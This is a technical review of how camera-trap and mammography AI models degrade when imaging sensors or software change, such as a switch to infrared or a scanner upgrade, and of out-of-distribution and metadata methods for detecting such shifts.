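At least three things change at dusk: the camera records near infrared instead of colour, the scene beyond the lamp is dark, and different animals come out. Santoro and colleagues sorted pictures into day and night by comparing each picture's timestamp with the times of sunrise and sunset, so their results combine the effects of all three changes.

Comparing the same species by day and at night partly controls for differences between the animals photographed. Recall still fell at night for foxes but didn't change significantly for deer and wild boar, so infrared alone is unlikely to cause a large loss for big animals, at least with models trained on infrared images. Foxes are smaller and move fast, and Santoro and colleagues suspect that the poorer image quality under an infrared flash makes animals harder to identify. The drop in the volunteers'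 recall supports this. People don't need training on infrared images to recognise a fox, so if they miss more animals at night, the images themselves are probably harder to read.

The opposite combination, infrared in daytime, also occurs. *Advice Needed* (2019), a post on a conservation technology forum by a doctoral student working in the Brazilian Amazon, describes cameras that often switch to infrared by day because so little light reaches the forest floor. The student noticed this by looking at the pictures. Some species in the forest look alike except for their colour, which neither a person nor a model can recover from an infrared image. The student had used cameras from two manufacturers, asked whether the light threshold for switching could be changed, and reported that one manufacturer's help page discussed the problem without solving it.

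Such daytime pictures could help separate the causes. If a model recognises the same species less well in daytime infrared than in daytime colour, the hour can't be the reason, although the infrared pictures would still come from darker spots. Researchers could also put two cameras side by side at night, one with a white flash and one with an infrared flash. Both would photograph the same animals in the same darkness, so most of the difference in recognition would come from the sensor mode and the lamp. The white flash might frighten some animals, but the researchers could compare only the moments when both cameras took a picture.

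The two sets of pictures should also come from the same weeks. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each. Without further training, BioCLIP 2, a model trained on a large collection of biological images, identified species with more than 90% accuracy at 161 of the cameras and 50 to 80% accuracy at another 162. On 20 of the cameras, the researchers then fine-tuned the model in the usual way on each camera's earlier pictures and tested it on the later ones. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the small and uneven numbers of examples per species and to month-to-month changes in the animals and background. Accuracy can therefore differ between winter night pictures and summer day pictures from the same camera for reasons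 unrelated to infrared.

### From wrong labels to wrong maps

Ecologists use the labels to estimate occupancy, the probability that a species used a given site during the season. Their models allow for missed animals by comparing repeated surveys of each site, but the models Santoro and colleagues used assume that every reported animal was really there. The table gives the middle estimate across the park from each method's labels.

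| Animal | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rabbits and hares | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Badger | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Deer were almost everywhere, so a few wrong labels made no difference. Rabbits and hares were rare, and DeepFaune's labels made them look three times as widespread as they were. For wild boar and foxes, both models' labels gave estimates that were too high where the animals were scarce and too low where they were common. (The paper prints identical figures for these two species, which may be a mistake, so they are not in the table.)

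Missing a rabbit often does little harm, because the camera may photograph another one later in the same survey period. But a single false detection marks the whole period as a sighting, and later photos can't correct it. Santoro and colleagues varied precision and recall from 50 to 100% in simulations, and precision influenced the error more than 20 times as much as recall did.

These estimates use day and night pictures together, so they don't show how much of the error comes from infrared. But almost all the rabbits, hares and badgers appeared at night, so the estimates for these animals depend mostly on night pictures. The study recommends raising precision and including label uncertainty in the occupancy estimates, but it didn't repair the models.

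### A software upgrade in breast screening

A case from Aberdeen shows more directly how a change of equipment can disrupt a model's results. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial breast cancer detection program, on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. Human readers had already assessed them all, so Mia's results did not affect patients. In screening, the recall rate is the share of women the clinic calls back for more tests, not the measure of a detector's performance that is also called recall.

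Mia gives each visit a score from 0 to 1. The manufacturer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for calling a woman back at 0.1117. At this threshold Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, while the clinic had called back 5.0%. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several machines, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, which the clinic used.

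Mia still ranked the women well. Given one woman with a cancer found at screening and one without, it would score the woman with cancer higher about 95% of the time. The main problem was the threshold, so Kheiron calculated a new one from part of the Aberdeen data.

With the new threshold, the recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, each on a different date, although Mia itself hadn't changed. The researchers checked the technical information stored in the image headers and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, in a mobile unit, had kept the old version.

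| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The different upgrade dates make this good evidence. A change in the season or in which women attended would be unlikely to coincide with each machine's upgrade. The human reader also did about as well after the upgrade as before, so the images hadn't become harder to read in general.

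Kheiron then calculated separate thresholds for the two versions, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. On the 45,444 visits not used for this calibration, these thresholds lowered Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%, still more than double the first reader's 5.4%. Mia would have called back about 16,000 fewer women. It would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 298 at the original threshold and 261 for the first reader.

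Calibration also needed confirmed cancers, which are rare in screening. The period after the upgrade contained so few that the researchers had to add 35 cases. A clinic can't collect enough confirmed cancers immediately after upgrading its machines.

### What later screening studies found

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a newer version of Mia in live screening at the same site in 2023. Because of the earlier results, the clinic paused changes to the hardware and software of its X-ray machines during the study. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before the start, but time and governance rules didn't allow it, so the researchers used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia flagged 14.6% of the 10,889 women, somewhat more than the earlier 13.0%. This may have been chance, or the machines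 may have received another software version before the study began.

Human readers caught most of Mia's false alarms before the women were called back. After two readers had finished as usual, people reviewed 1,345 cases that only Mia had flagged. They called back 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers. The high rate of false alarms therefore mainly meant more work for staff, and most of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. If women had been called back on Mia's flags alone, many healthy women would have been sent for further tests.

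A different program had similar trouble with the Selenia Dimensions. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on past images from five British screening services. The system would have called back 10.9% of women screened on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those screened on the older Lorad Selenia. The two groups were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole difference. But because programs from two developers had similar trouble, a fault specific to Mia is a less likely explanation for Mia's results.

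The researchers then ran the Google system silently at 12 sites in London, so it did not influence patient care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, they checked the recall rates and raised the thresholds.

| | Google system, first period | First reader, first period | Google system, after correction | First reader, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
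| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The aim was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met it, but service 2 was still more than five points above the first reader. Kelly and colleagues attribute the original mismatch to several changes over about eight years, including newer machines, different mixes of patients and human readers who had become more reluctant to call women back. Rates also varied a lot from week to week, so a correction based on two weeks of data could only be rough. The system still ranked cases as well as it had in the older data.

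A machine can also lower the scores, which is more dangerous because fewer alarms can look like an improvement. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a third program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The researchers first chose one threshold for all three types of machine, 23 on the program's scale of 0 to 100, and then a separate one for each type. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that the program flagged, including those that doctors found within a year of a screening that had seemed normal.

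| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the common threshold, the program raised few alarms on images from the Philips machine and missed about a third of the cancers. A separate threshold for that machine improved sensitivity, but it was still well below the 94.3% that human readers reached on the same machine. The Philips images included only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could be from about 60 to 90%. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which usually makes thresholds look better than they would on new images.

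If an upgrade adds 0.15 to every score, adding 0.15 to the threshold restores the same decisions as before. But if the new images lower the scores of some cancers until they equal those of healthy women, no threshold can separate the two. The Aberdeen upgrade was closer to the first case. The Philips machine seems to have had some of the second problem too, and Blum and colleagues advise either training the program further for that machine or not using it there.

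The effect of an imaging change depends on the model as well as the machine. In breast ultrasound, *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that some models coped well with an imaging software update while others generalized poorly. A clinic therefore can't assume that its model will handle an upgrade just because another clinic's model did.

### Tesla's new cameras

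According to trade-press reports, the cameras in Tesla's newer cars have about 5 megapixels, compared with 1.2 in older ones. These reports are much weaker evidence than the screening studies because they don't include error rates for the old and new cameras.

The change matters to a network even though the picture looks better to a person. If the field of view stays the same, quadrupling the number of pixels makes every object about twice as wide and twice as high in pixels, so a pedestrian who was 40 pixels tall is now about 80. Software can shrink the new frames to the old size, which restores the familiar object sizes but discards most of the extra detail. Differences in colour, noise and brightness range may remain, because the images come from a different chip and lens. A network trained on full-size frames could use the extra detail, but training it requires enough driving video from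 the new cameras.

Owners' reports that a newer Tesla drives better or worse can't show what effect the cameras had, because the newer cars also have a different computer and Tesla updates the driving software often. A useful test would be to mount the old and new cameras on one car, run the same network on both recordings and count its mistakes against the same labels.

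## Detecting unfamiliar images from the model's own outputs

The Aberdeen researchers noticed the software upgrade because Mia suddenly flagged far more women than before. The yard detector may give no such sign. If it misses people after dusk, it draws fewer boxes, but even a perfect detector would draw fewer boxes on a quiet night. Before drawing the boxes, however, the network calculates thousands of numbers that the guard never sees. These may look unusual for an infrared frame even when the boxes don't.

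An out-of-distribution (OOD) score reduces the model's outputs for an image to a single number, which the system compares with a threshold. Most of these scores require no retraining, so they are easy to add to an existing system. The most obvious one is the model's confidence in its answer, but this can be high even for images unlike anything in the training data.

### Why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar image

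The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all classes).

If the logits for "person", "lorry" and "empty yard" are 6, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, and "person" gets a probability of 403.4 ÷ 407.1 = 0.991. The probabilities add up to 1 for every image, even an X-ray, because the classifier has no option for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small leads, so a logit 5 higher than another gives a probability about 148 times as high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%.

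*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that almost every network built from ReLUs and ordinary linear layers becomes extremely confident far from its training data. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and a positive output, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights change when ReLUs switch, so the possible inputs are divided into regions with different weights. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it.

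Multiplying all of an image's input values by a growing factor α moves the input along a straight line. For almost any image, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each logit is a slope times α plus a constant. Suppose there are two classes with slopes of 3 and 2, and both constants are 0. The first class's logit is larger by α, so its probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α)), which is already 0.99995 at α = 10. The top probability approaches 1 even if the input has nothing to do with the classes. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect.

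The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because a pixel value can't go above 255. To test images within the valid range, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by the smallest factor that made a network 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into that range. For the four normally trained networks, confidence stayed above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images.

Ordinary photographs caused milder overconfidence. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its top probability averaged 94.9% on new photographs from the same set and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. An 80% probability makes an answer look fairly safe, but none of the ten classes can be right for a house number.

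Training can reduce this. Hein and colleagues trained another copy of the network to give every class the same probability on noise images, including the variations on which it was most confident. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other animals and objects, it stayed at 76.4%. An infrared frame of the yard is much closer to an ordinary photograph than to noise, so this training probably won't help much after dusk.

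### Setting a threshold and measuring the result

A probability can be misleading on its own and still be useful for ranking images. The digit classifier's predictions on noise had an average probability of 91%, but its predictions on real digits usually had a higher one. To measure how well a score separates two groups, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted as the threshold changes.

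The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, if high scores mean "familiar". Suppose three familiar images score 9, 7 and 5, and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 2. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for digits and noise.

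A deployed system needs a single threshold, usually set to accept 95% of familiar images. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that this threshold also accepts. With 1,000 daytime frames from the yard, the owner could sort the scores and put the threshold just above the 50 lowest. If 300 of 1,000 infrared frames score above it, the FPR95 is 30%. The owner can choose the threshold before the new camera arrives, but needs infrared frames to measure the FPR95. The threshold also rejects 5% of ordinary daytime frames, which is a lot for a camera that runs all day.

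### Five ways to score an image

The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the probability of the top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. It distinguished a CIFAR-10 classifier's familiar images from photographs of places such as rooms and streets with an AUROC of 95%, even though the classifier's average confidence on those photographs was 72%.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (6, 1, 0) and (4, −1, −2) give identical probabilities, even though all three are lower by 2 in the second case. If unfamiliar images tend to produce lower logits overall, the MSP throws that clue away. The energy score keeps it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an image as minus the log-sum-exp of its logits:

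log-sum-exp = ln(sum of e^(logit) over all classes).

The detector treats an image with a high log-sum-exp, or low energy, as familiar. An image with logits of (6, 1, 0) has a top probability of 0.991 and a log-sum-exp of 6.01, while one with logits of (4, 0.5, 0) has a top probability of 0.954 and a log-sum-exp of 4.05. The logarithm of the top probability is the top logit minus the log-sum-exp, so the difference between these two images mostly cancels out in the MSP. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph had a top probability of 1.0 and a log-sum-exp of 11.19, while a house number had a top probability of 0.99 and a log-sum-exp of 7.11.

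Results over whole datasets are more convincing evidence for a score than a wide gap between two images, because a value of 7.11 doesn't stand out if familiar images range from 3 to 12. With a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 on six sets of unfamiliar images from 51.04% to 33.01%. On house numbers, the FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%. The AUROC covers all thresholds, so the FPR95 is more relevant for a system with one fixed threshold.

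Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with p(x), the density of the images, because training tends to lower the energy of familiar images. But adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing the usual training loss, so the loss doesn't determine the energy, which weakens the argument. The case for the energy score therefore rests on experiments like theirs.

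A second group of scores uses features, the activations of the layer just before the logits. A network can have a thousand or more features and only three logits, so many changes in the features don't affect the logits at all. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features of an image are from those of each class in the training data, allowing for the natural spread of each feature. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the squared distance to class c as

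(a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c),

where a is the list of features, μ_c the class average and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within the classes. The score is the smallest of these distances over all the classes, and a large value means "unfamiliar".

When two features are independent, the formula divides each feature's difference from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. Suppose the average for "person" is (5, 2) and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. An image at (7, 2) has a squared distance of (2 ÷ 2)² = 1, while one at (5, 4) has a squared distance of (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16. Both differ from the average by 2, but the second difference is much more unusual because that feature normally varies less. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

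The nearest-neighbour score does not make this assumption. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it as the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image. If the nearest training images are at distances of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, the score for k = 3 is 1.4. Setting k above 1 keeps a single unusual training image from determining the score. If one thermal picture were in the training set, a new thermal frame might be very close to it, but the frame's second and third neighbours would still be far away. The drawback is that the system has to store features from the training images and search through them.

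Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine features and logits by adding an artificial class for unfamiliar images. Their method, virtual-logit matching, has five steps:

1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no added constants.
2. Find the directions along which the training features extend furthest from this origin. Together they form the principal space.
3. Remove the part of a new image's features that lies in the principal space. The length of what is left is the residual.
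4. Multiply the residual by α, the average top logit in training divided by the average residual in training. The product is the virtual logit.
5. Apply softmax to the real logits and the virtual one together. The probability of the virtual class is the ViM score.

Suppose the average top logit is 6 and the average residual is 1.5, so α is 4. A familiar image with logits of (6, 1, 0) and a residual of 1.5 gets a virtual logit of 6 and a score of 0.50. An unfamiliar image with logits of (4, 0.5, 0) and a residual of 2 gets a virtual logit of 8 and a score of 0.98. ViM ranks images in the same order as the virtual logit minus the log-sum-exp of the original logits, so it amounts to the energy score with a correction for unusual features. With one ImageNet network, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.91% on four sets of new classes, compared with 86.62% for the best earlier score.

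| Score | Calculated from | Needed from the training data | Sign of an unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Logits | Nothing | Low |
| Log-sum-exp (minus energy) | Logits | Nothing | Low |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Class averages and covariance | High |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Features | Stored features | High |
| ViM | Features and logits | Principal space and α | High |

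The last column matters because published papers and software differ on whether a high or low score means an image is familiar. An owner who bought the model may not have its training data, and so may be unable to use the scores that the third column lists as needing it.

All five scores come from research on classifiers with a fixed list of classes. CLIP instead measures how similar an image is to written class names. *In or Out?* (2023) describes a version of the MSP for CLIP, which applies softmax to these similarities and takes the largest result. A person detector poses a harder problem because it calculates probabilities for individual boxes. If it draws no box, there is no top probability to check, even though it may have missed somebody in that frame. Feature-based scores can use the features of the whole frame, so they still produce a number when there are no boxes.

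### When unfamiliar images look more likely

*Do deep generative models know what they don't know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reported that generative models can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Training a second, generative network to estimate p(x) from the colour frames and rejecting any frame with a low density seems more direct, but it can therefore miss unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite this finding as a reason for choosing other methods.

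Suppose, for example, that a model treats a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels as 50,176 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The image with the highest density has the value 0 at every pixel, so it is a flat grey rectangle. A typical image from this model looks like static, and the natural logarithm of its density is lower by about 25,088, half the number of pixels. The rectangle's density is therefore about e^25,088 times as high, but the model would practically never generate anything like it because there are so many more ways to produce static.

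Real generative models are far more complicated, but they may give smooth, low-contrast images high densities for a similar reason. A thermal frame with full-range scaling, which leaves very little contrast, could get a higher density than a detailed colour photograph. Rejecting images with unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones would catch the grey rectangle, but not an unfamiliar image whose density fell within the normal range.

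### How the scores coped with different camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested OOD scores on photographs taken with a range of camera settings. They built a small dark room with a 55-inch television, a Canon camera one metre away and two ceiling lamps. They showed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on the television and photographed each one with the lamps on and off. They used 64 combinations of ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture for half of the pictures, and 27 for the other half. They also took five photographs of each picture with automatic exposure under each lighting condition. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

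The table gives accuracy in percent for the half with 27 combinations. The last column is the result for the most successful manual settings.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, broader training | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
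| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 lost 54 percentage points of accuracy with automatic exposure, while DINOv2-g, a version of DINOv2 with over a billion weights, lost about 10. These losses came entirely from the screen, light and camera settings, since the pictures were the same. The best settings brought the small EfficientNet-B0 almost back to its original accuracy, and above the accuracy of the much larger OpenCLIP-h using automatic exposure. But Baek and colleagues identified the best settings from results on the same test pictures, so a real camera would probably gain less.

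Automatic exposure is meant to find a good setting, but for ResNet-50 it did worse than the average manual setting. Baek and colleagues explain that it is designed to produce photographs that look good to people, and that a different exposure may work better for a model. The dark room may also have contributed. The camera measured light over the whole frame, and the researchers then cropped each photograph to the picture, so the exposure may have suited the surroundings better than the picture. The 54-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of the drop automatic exposure would cause outdoors.

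The researchers tested five OOD scores with EfficientNet-B0: MSP, ViM, and three that modify the network's calculations before computing the score. ODIN slightly alters the input and rescales the logits before taking the top probability. ReAct caps unusually high activations. ASH sets most activations in the second-to-last layer to zero and may adjust the rest.

One test measured how well the scores rejected images of new classes, and ViM did best. The other used Averly and Chao's definition of OOD, and measured how well the scores accepted photographs that the model classified correctly and rejected those it got wrong. The order nearly reversed in this second test, where MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently did better than the newer ViM and ASH. As the model's accuracy approached zero under the most extreme settings, ViM scored the photographs as increasingly familiar.

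The ViM formula allows this. In the earlier example, logits of (4, 0.5, 0) and a residual of 2 gave a score of 0.98. Suppose a badly exposed photograph has the same low logits, but so little detail that all its features are weak and its residual is only 0.75. The virtual logit is then 3 and the score is 0.26, so the photograph looks more familiar than an ordinary image, which scores 0.50. Baek and colleagues explain the failure similarly, saying that images of new classes tend to contain features outside the principal space, while a change of exposure mostly alters the proportions of features the network has already learned.

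The MSP has an advantage in the second test because models often have low confidence when they get an image wrong. The result is still just as useful to someone who wants to know when to distrust the model. The pattern also held when Baek and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet18 and two vision transformers. ViM's lead on new classes was less stable, as it did notably worse on them with ResNet18 than with EfficientNet-B0.

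These results cover only camera settings within visible light. The experiment used one camera model to photograph a screen, which doesn't cast shadows or reflect lamplight as real objects do. Still, the explanation for ViM's failure suggests how it might perform on infrared images. Near-infrared frames resemble black-and-white photographs, so they might mostly contain known features in unusual proportions, and ViM might miss them. Thermal frames might contain more features outside the principal space, in which case ViM would work better on them. Both predictions depend on the network, and testing them requires real infrared images.

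ImageNet-ES was made by photographing a screen 202,000 times, which is slow. *ImageNet-sES*, its simulated successor, uses networks that learn to make an ordinary picture look as if a camera had taken it with particular settings. The networks need as few as 200 real photographs per setting, and these don't have to show the same pictures as the originals. The simulated images reproduce effects such as blown-out highlights at long exposures and more noise at high ISO, and adding them to the training data made classifiers more robust on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Simulating near infrared would be harder, because two jackets with the same colour in a photograph can reflect near infrared quite differently, so a network could only make a plausible guess at their brightness.

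### What newer methods change

Guglielmo and Masana found a reason why some popular scores fail on newer networks. One version of ASH, ASH-S, and a related method called SCALE multiply activations by a factor that depends on

r = (sum of all activations) ÷ (sum of the largest activations).

In an older network such as ResNet-50, a ReLU removes all negative activations before this step, so r is at least 1. Many newer networks keep negative values, which can make the total small or even negative, and the multiplication then no longer works as intended. The table gives the AUROC in percent for ImageNet networks tested on images of new classes.

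| Score | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 79.12 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 68.64 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 81.48 |

ASH-S is one of the best scores for ResNet-50 but far worse than guessing for the transformer ViT-B/16, where it ranked the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the familiar one in 77% of pairs. ViT-B/16 keeps negative activations, and so does EfficientNet-B0, which casts some doubt on ASH's poor result in ImageNet-ES. Negative activations can't be the whole explanation, because ASH also did badly there with ResNet18, which uses ReLUs.

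Guglielmo and Masana's own method, ranked activation shift (RAS), keeps the order of the activations but replaces their values. The largest activation gets the average value of the largest activation in training, the second largest gets the average of the second largest, and so on. If those averages are 3, 2 and 1, activations of (9, 1, 4) become (3, 1, 2). The network then calculates its logits from the new values, and the logits are used to compute a score such as energy. RAS was less accurate than SCALE on ResNet-50 but much more consistent across networks.

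If a low-contrast infrared frame halves every activation without changing their order, RAS gives it exactly the same score as the original frame. This is useful if the model still answers correctly, but not if the owner wants a warning that the sensor has changed.

Other researchers accept that no single score suits every network and try to predict which will work. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on several types of network. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at catching misclassified images for both convolutional networks and transformers, which agrees with the ImageNet-ES results. For spotting new classes, the best score depended on the network, how different the new images were, and how tightly the features of each class clustered.

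Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this clustering, all from the training data, to predict a shortlist of scores for a new network. They trained the predictor on one type of network and tested it on another. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlist reduced the gap to the best possible choice by 55 to 80%. However, they counted the best score on each shortlist, which someone without labelled test images couldn't identify.

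In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for new classes after every image has changed, for instance because of fog. They applied 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, to images of both familiar and new classes. On ImageNet, scores that rely on statistics from the training data, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM, fell to an AUROC of around 50%, which means they separated new classes from familiar ones about as well as chance. This AUROC doesn't measure whether the scores detect the corruption itself. Nearly all the corrupted images may have scored as unfamiliar, which would be useful in a system that has to detect a new sensor.

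Their method, DART, replaces the training statistics with two reference points that it updates as images arrive. It splits the first batch into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar images using the MSP, and averages the features of each group. A later image gets the score

1 − (distance to the familiar average) ÷ (sum of the distances to both averages).

An image at a distance of 2 from the familiar average and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 1 − 2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 0.75. DART then updates both averages with each new batch. In tests on corrupted ImageNet pictures and corrupted pictures of textures, it improved the AUROC by about 15 percentage points over earlier methods.

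In the yard, DART might help find a fox among people in infrared, but it adapts to the change to infrared and isn't designed to report it. In the main tests, half the images in each batch were unfamiliar. A yard camera may go weeks without recording an unknown animal, but the step that divides each batch into two groups would still put some frames in the unfamiliar group.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, try to measure only the part of a shift that affects the model. Their score for an image x is

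Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where f is one output of the model, such as the probability of its top class. The term ∇f(x) gives the change in this output for a small change in each pixel. The term ∇log p(x) gives the direction in which the image would most quickly become more typical of the training data. Their product is large if moving the image back towards the training data would also change the output a lot. The first term, Δf(x), measures how the output curves and makes the average score 0 on training images.

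In one of Kozyra and Reinert's experiments, the model was most sensitive when one input rose and another fell. Shifting the data in that direction produced a high error and a high TASTE score. Shifts in other directions did less harm and produced lower scores, while a score based only on the density of the data hardly distinguished between the directions. This makes TASTE attractive to an owner who wants alarms only for infrared frames that the detector misreads.

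TASTE needs a separate model of the training images to estimate ∇log p(x), which is a serious weakness for a new modality. A model trained only on colour photographs has no good basis for estimating how to make a thermal frame more typical. The theory also assumes that the density of the training data is above zero wherever new images fall, which may not be true for a new modality. Kozyra and Reinert's image experiments used digits and photographs with artificial changes.

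### Testing the scores on infrared images

The yard owner can't predict how a score will respond to infrared from good results on new classes or camera settings. Even the COVID-19 test by Yang, Zhou and Liu doesn't show the effect of a change of modality alone, because its result combines the CT scans with the X-rays of bones.

A direct test could use the image pairs in LLVIP or FLIR. It would set the threshold on well-lit visible images that the model wasn't trained on, then run the model on both versions of each test scene to measure the AUROC and FPR95 for telling the modalities apart. The comparison should include daytime pairs, so that darkness isn't mistaken for a change of modality.

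A second measurement should use only the infrared images and test whether the score separates frames the detector gets right from those it gets wrong. The two results could easily differ. For example, a score that rejected every infrared frame would detect the new sensor perfectly but would not help the guard decide which boxes to trust. For a person detector, the second measurement must count missed people as errors. Otherwise, a frame in which the detector missed everyone and drew no boxes would pass as correct.

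## Detecting a sensor change from metadata, pixels and batches of images

There are often more direct ways to detect a change of sensor than an OOD score, which is based on the detector's own calculations. The yard camera's software controls the infrared-blocking filter, so it could send the filter's position with every frame. Without that information, a program can look for signs of infrared in the pixels or compare the latest few hundred frames with older ones.

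### Reading the metadata

Metadata is information stored with an image, such as the camera's make and model. The owner lists the cameras and settings the detector has been tested on, and sends any image whose metadata doesn't match the list to a person. This check needs no training data, takes almost no computing time, and works from the first image.

This only works with the right metadata field, though. The yard camera has the same model name by day and at night, so the owner needs the current position of the filter. An "automatic" setting isn't enough, because it doesn't show which mode the camera is in. The model name also stays the same if somebody removes the filter from an ordinary colour camera.

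Medical images come with much more metadata. Hospitals store scans in DICOM, a standard file format whose header describes the patient, the examination and the machine. The header's Modality field contains a short code such as CT, or MG for mammography. The Cancer Imaging Archive's *C.7.3.1.1.1 Modality* also lists TG for thermography and XC for photographs from an external camera. A rule that admits only MG images to a breast-screening program would reject a thermal image. But XC doesn't show whether a photograph is in colour or near infrared, and OT, for "other", gives almost no information.

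In *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025) examined the headers of 151,090 studies from two departments of a German hospital. The Modality field was consistently present. The body part was missing from 32% of the series, or 24% after excluding non-image series such as structured reports. The field for left or right had no valid value in 95% of the series. Many body parts have no side, but even 46% of the knee series lacked an entry. The researchers didn't compare the entries with the images, so some of the Modality codes could be wrong.

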